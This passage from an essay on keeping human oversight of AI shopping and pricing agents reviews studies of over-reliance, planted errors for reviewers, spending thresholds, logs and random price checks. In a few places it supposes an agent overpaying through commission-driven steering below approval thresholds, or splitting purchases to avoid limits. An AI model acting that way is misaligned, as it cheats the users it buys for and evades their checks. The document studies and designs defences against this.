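The forcing designs helped, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. They also copied the AI's wrong answer, including the replacement, nearly as often as people using the ordinary designs (26% against 30%, a difference that could be due to chance). Over all the questions, people gave about as many correct answers with the forcing designs as with the ordinary ones, roughly twice as many as without AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting half a minute.

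People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but that gap could be due to chance. Later papers sometimes describe a stronger dislike than these ratings show. The people who most liked and trusted the system tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily choose the less protective one.

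Newer tests have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This improved their accuracy and interrupted them less than a pause on every decision would have. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forcing designs among the methods that have helped and finds no effect from showing people how uncertain the AI is.

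*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to supervising an agent. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both, while a control group answered neither. People asked about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people asked the what-if questions, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful.

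Ghosh and colleagues ran a second analysis that adjusted for differences between participants. In this analysis, the people asked about assumptions did worse than the control group, and the four groups ranked in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. The tasks with errors also looked easier, although they were harder in the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the software had counted correct answers as incorrect, but Ghosh and colleagues don't mention this. Until somebody resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question.

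All these experiments measured decisions that people made with AI. They don't show whether thinking first preserves skill over months of use.

Making an answer easier to check may work better than making people think harder. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An approval screen could apply this by showing the £28 heater beside the £31 one, so the owner could see the difference at a glance.

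The wording of advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental-health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without it. A pricing agent could similarly report that two rivals charge £2 less for a kettle, without recommending a price.

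### Keeping reviewers alert

A person reviewing an AI agent's orders who hasn't seen a bad one for weeks may stop looking for one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agent's real proposals and checking whether the reviewer catches them. If she misses too many, her employer could give her a break, other work or more training. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this method with AI agents.

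Planted errors could also reduce the contracting problem that Bastani and Cachon describe, because the employer would know which orders a clerk should have rejected. Suppose each check again takes effort the clerk values at £1, and the employer plants an error in one order in twenty. A £20 bonus for each planted error he catches would make careful checking worth £1 per order on average. He can't tell planted errors from real ones, so he has to look for both. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, or the clerk could collect every bonus by rejecting every order.

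The employer needs many planted errors to judge one reviewer. If a clerk catches 16 out of 20, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. It's easy to plant an order for 4,000 heaters, but an overpriced order tests the clerk fairly only if he has some way to find the lower price. An owner who works alone can't plant the errors because she would recognise them, so the agent's developer would have to plant them and make sure no planted order reached a supplier.

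Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the records to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. If a manager expects every review to last at least 20 seconds, reviewers can wait 20 seconds before clicking "yes". Reporting results only for a whole team would protect individuals, but the employer then couldn't pay a bonus to the person who caught an error.

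Breaks, shifts and limits on workload address tiredness directly. The vigilance studies Bainbridge cited give some reason to keep monitoring sessions short, though they don't show how many purchases a person can review well in an hour. Reducing the number of requests may not be enough by itself, since it didn't make the rule-setters in Yan's experiment more careful.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with and without AI. It might keep their skills in use, but the Polish doctors alternated between AI-assisted and unaided work, and their unaided work still got worse. Rotation also means more handovers, and Citigroup's monitoring failed shortly after one team handed over to another that didn't normally do the job.

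The person who approves a purchase should preferably not be the one who benefits from it. A buyer whose bonus depends on full shelves has a reason to approve an expensive order, whereas a colleague in accounts doesn't. This recommendation is based on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments with agents. Separating the roles is practical in a firm with spare staff, but harder for a shop owner with one assistant, and most shoppers have nobody else to approve their purchases.

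### Rules for spending

A payment company can enforce a spending limit by comparing two numbers. Rules about kinds of action are harder to enforce because software has to work out what each action does. Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories, then simulated a user who had forbidden one category. The program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

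In Yan's experiment with people, most rules were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the participant. The few "allow" and "never" rules, which settled the decision in advance, applied to 46 unrequested actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). Participants blocked only 33% of the actions that came back to them for a decision. People who chose "never" may have been more cautious anyway, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

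Some participants had a good reason to choose "ask", because a ban on all spending would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride they wanted. But a ban on reading private information would have blocked no necessary action, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. Setting rules didn't clearly save time. People with rules spent 129 seconds setting them and handling later requests, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything, and the difference could be due to chance.

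Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the amount or the recipient, might be easier to commit to. For example, a rule based on the amount could apply to a hypothetical household whose agent makes 30 purchases of £10, eight of £50 and two of £400 in one month, for a total of £1,500.

| The agent asks before | Requests a month | Spending covered |
|---|---|---|
| Every purchase | 40 | £1,500 (100%) |
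| Purchases above £20 | 10 | £1,200 (80%) |
| Purchases above £100 | 2 | £800 (53%) |

With a £100 threshold, each request covers £400 of spending. Lowering the threshold to £20 adds eight requests that cover £50 each, and removing it adds another 30 that cover £10 each. A household that wants few interruptions can therefore skip requests for most purchases and still check most of its spending.

A user who sees a bad purchase may not stop it. Suppose bad purchases are spread evenly across the spending and the user rejects 60% of those she sees, about the share of overreach that people in Yan's experiment blocked when every action needed their approval. A £20 threshold would then stop 48% of the bad spending, and a £100 threshold would stop 32%. The higher threshold would stop as much as the lower one only if getting two requests instead of ten led her to reject 90% of the bad purchases she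 saw.

A value threshold also misses steering across many small purchases. If the agent pays £10 for each of the 30 small items when another shop charges £9, the household overpays by £30 a month, or £360 a year, without getting a request about any of them. A monthly budget for small purchases would stop the agent from splitting a £400 purchase into many small ones, but it wouldn't reveal the overpayment, because £300 a month would look normal.

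Random checks could reveal such overpayment. Suppose the agent overpays on six of the 30 small purchases each month, and the household compares three of the 30, chosen at random, with other shops' prices. The household has about a 50% chance of finding at least one overpayment in the first month and about an 88% chance over three months. One higher price proves little, since shops' prices differ anyway, but repeatedly paying more to the same seller would be suspicious.

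Asking for confirmation whenever the agent's provider earns a commission would also cover small purchases, but the user could get 40 requests a month. The agent could instead list the small purchases once a month, with the commission and a rival's price beside each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because people can judge related actions together, and here it would show a pattern that the user could miss in 30 separate requests.

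### Undoing purchases, reading logs and changing agents

Some mistakes become obvious only after the agent has placed an order. Yan suggests letting users cancel an action during a countdown or undo it within a certain period afterwards, but didn't test either. The length of the delay should depend on the purchase, since waiting a day would matter little for a new washing machine but could ruin an order for tonight's dinner. Sellers would also bear the cost of more returns. Neither measure helps if nobody notices the mistake, for example that a heater was overpriced.

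A readable log makes it easier to notice such things, provided it includes the offers the agent rejected. A list of completed purchases would show the £31 heater but not the £28 one. The agent shouldn't be the only source for the log. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking an agent's summary against the raw record of its actions, and a shopper can at least compare the summary with her bank statement. Few people will read hundreds of entries, so detailed logs may be more useful to regulators and independent testers. Such logs also reveal a lot about a household, such as its medicines, debts and travel plans.

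A right to switch agents would help a user whose agent overpays, but only if she could take her preferences and purchase history with her and shops admitted the new agent. It might also make providers treat users better, because users could leave. That prediction rests on an economic argument, which assumes that users can tell a good agent from a bad one. Running two agents on the same requests for a week before switching would help users compare them. But moving years of shopping records to another company increases the risk that they will be stolen.

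### What to require and what to test first

| What people may lose | Measure | Who would have to act | Evidence | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing skill | Regular unaided work | Users and employers | Pilots who practise more fly better, but the effect of the guidance is unknown | Takes time, and may lower output |
| The chance to learn a skill | Staged access to AI | Employers and schools | Indirect, from experiments on learning | Slower work at first |
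| The ability to take over | Simulation | Employers and regulators | Required in aviation, untested for commercial agents | People may learn only the exercise |
| Independent judgement | Prompts to think first | Developers | Mixed results in short experiments | Delay and added complexity |
| Attention to rare errors | Planted errors | Employers and developers | Untested with agents | Surveillance of reviewers |
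| Attention over long periods | Breaks, rotation and workload limits | Employers | Older vigilance studies, mixed evidence on rotation | Staffing costs and handover mistakes |
| A reason to refuse | A separate reviewer | Employers | Reasoning about incentives | Wages for a second person |
| Control over large purchases | Spending limits and confirmation by value | Payment companies and developers | Hard limits worked in trading, value thresholds untested | False reassurance about small purchases |
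| An agent's loyalty | Disclosed commissions, rival prices and random checks | Developers and regulators | Indirect, from studies of easy checking | More information to read |
| The chance to correct mistakes | Cancellation periods and logs | Sellers and developers | Untested with shopping agents | Delays, returns and stored private data |
| The ability to leave | A right to switch agents | Regulators, developers and platforms | Economic argument | Data leaks during transfers |

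Governments could reasonably require some of these measures now. Payment companies can enforce a user's spending limit cheaply, and the limit works even when she is asleep. Governments could also require developers to provide a log that includes commissions and rejected offers, a way to export a user's data, and a button that cancels all pending orders, much like the kill function that trading firms must have. A regulator can check whether each of these exists. A log that proves less useful than expected does little harm if the company stores it safely.

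Where an agent's failure could seriously hurt other people, regulators could require staff to show regularly that they can do the work without the agent, as in aviation. The tests should include some surprises, and firms could decide how their staff practise. This would suit a trading desk or a company that buys medical supplies, but not the kettle shop.

Planted errors, rotation, staged access and prompts that ask people to think first all need trials before anyone makes them compulsory. The FAA's reluctance to set quotas for manual flying without evidence is a sensible precedent. A prompt that annoys people without catching any mistakes could appear millions of times a day, and Yan cites earlier research on how much time repeated privacy notices can take up. Making an agent's advice deliberately less accurate, as Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, would need much stronger evidence because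 it harms users from the start.

A large marketplace could run a trial with shops that already use its pricing agent, randomly assigning consenting owners to enter their own price first, see rival prices beside the agent's, or carry on as before. Six months later, it would count how many planted errors each group caught and have everyone price 20 products with the agent switched off. Owners' satisfaction would be a poor measure of success, since participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment preferred the less effective questions.
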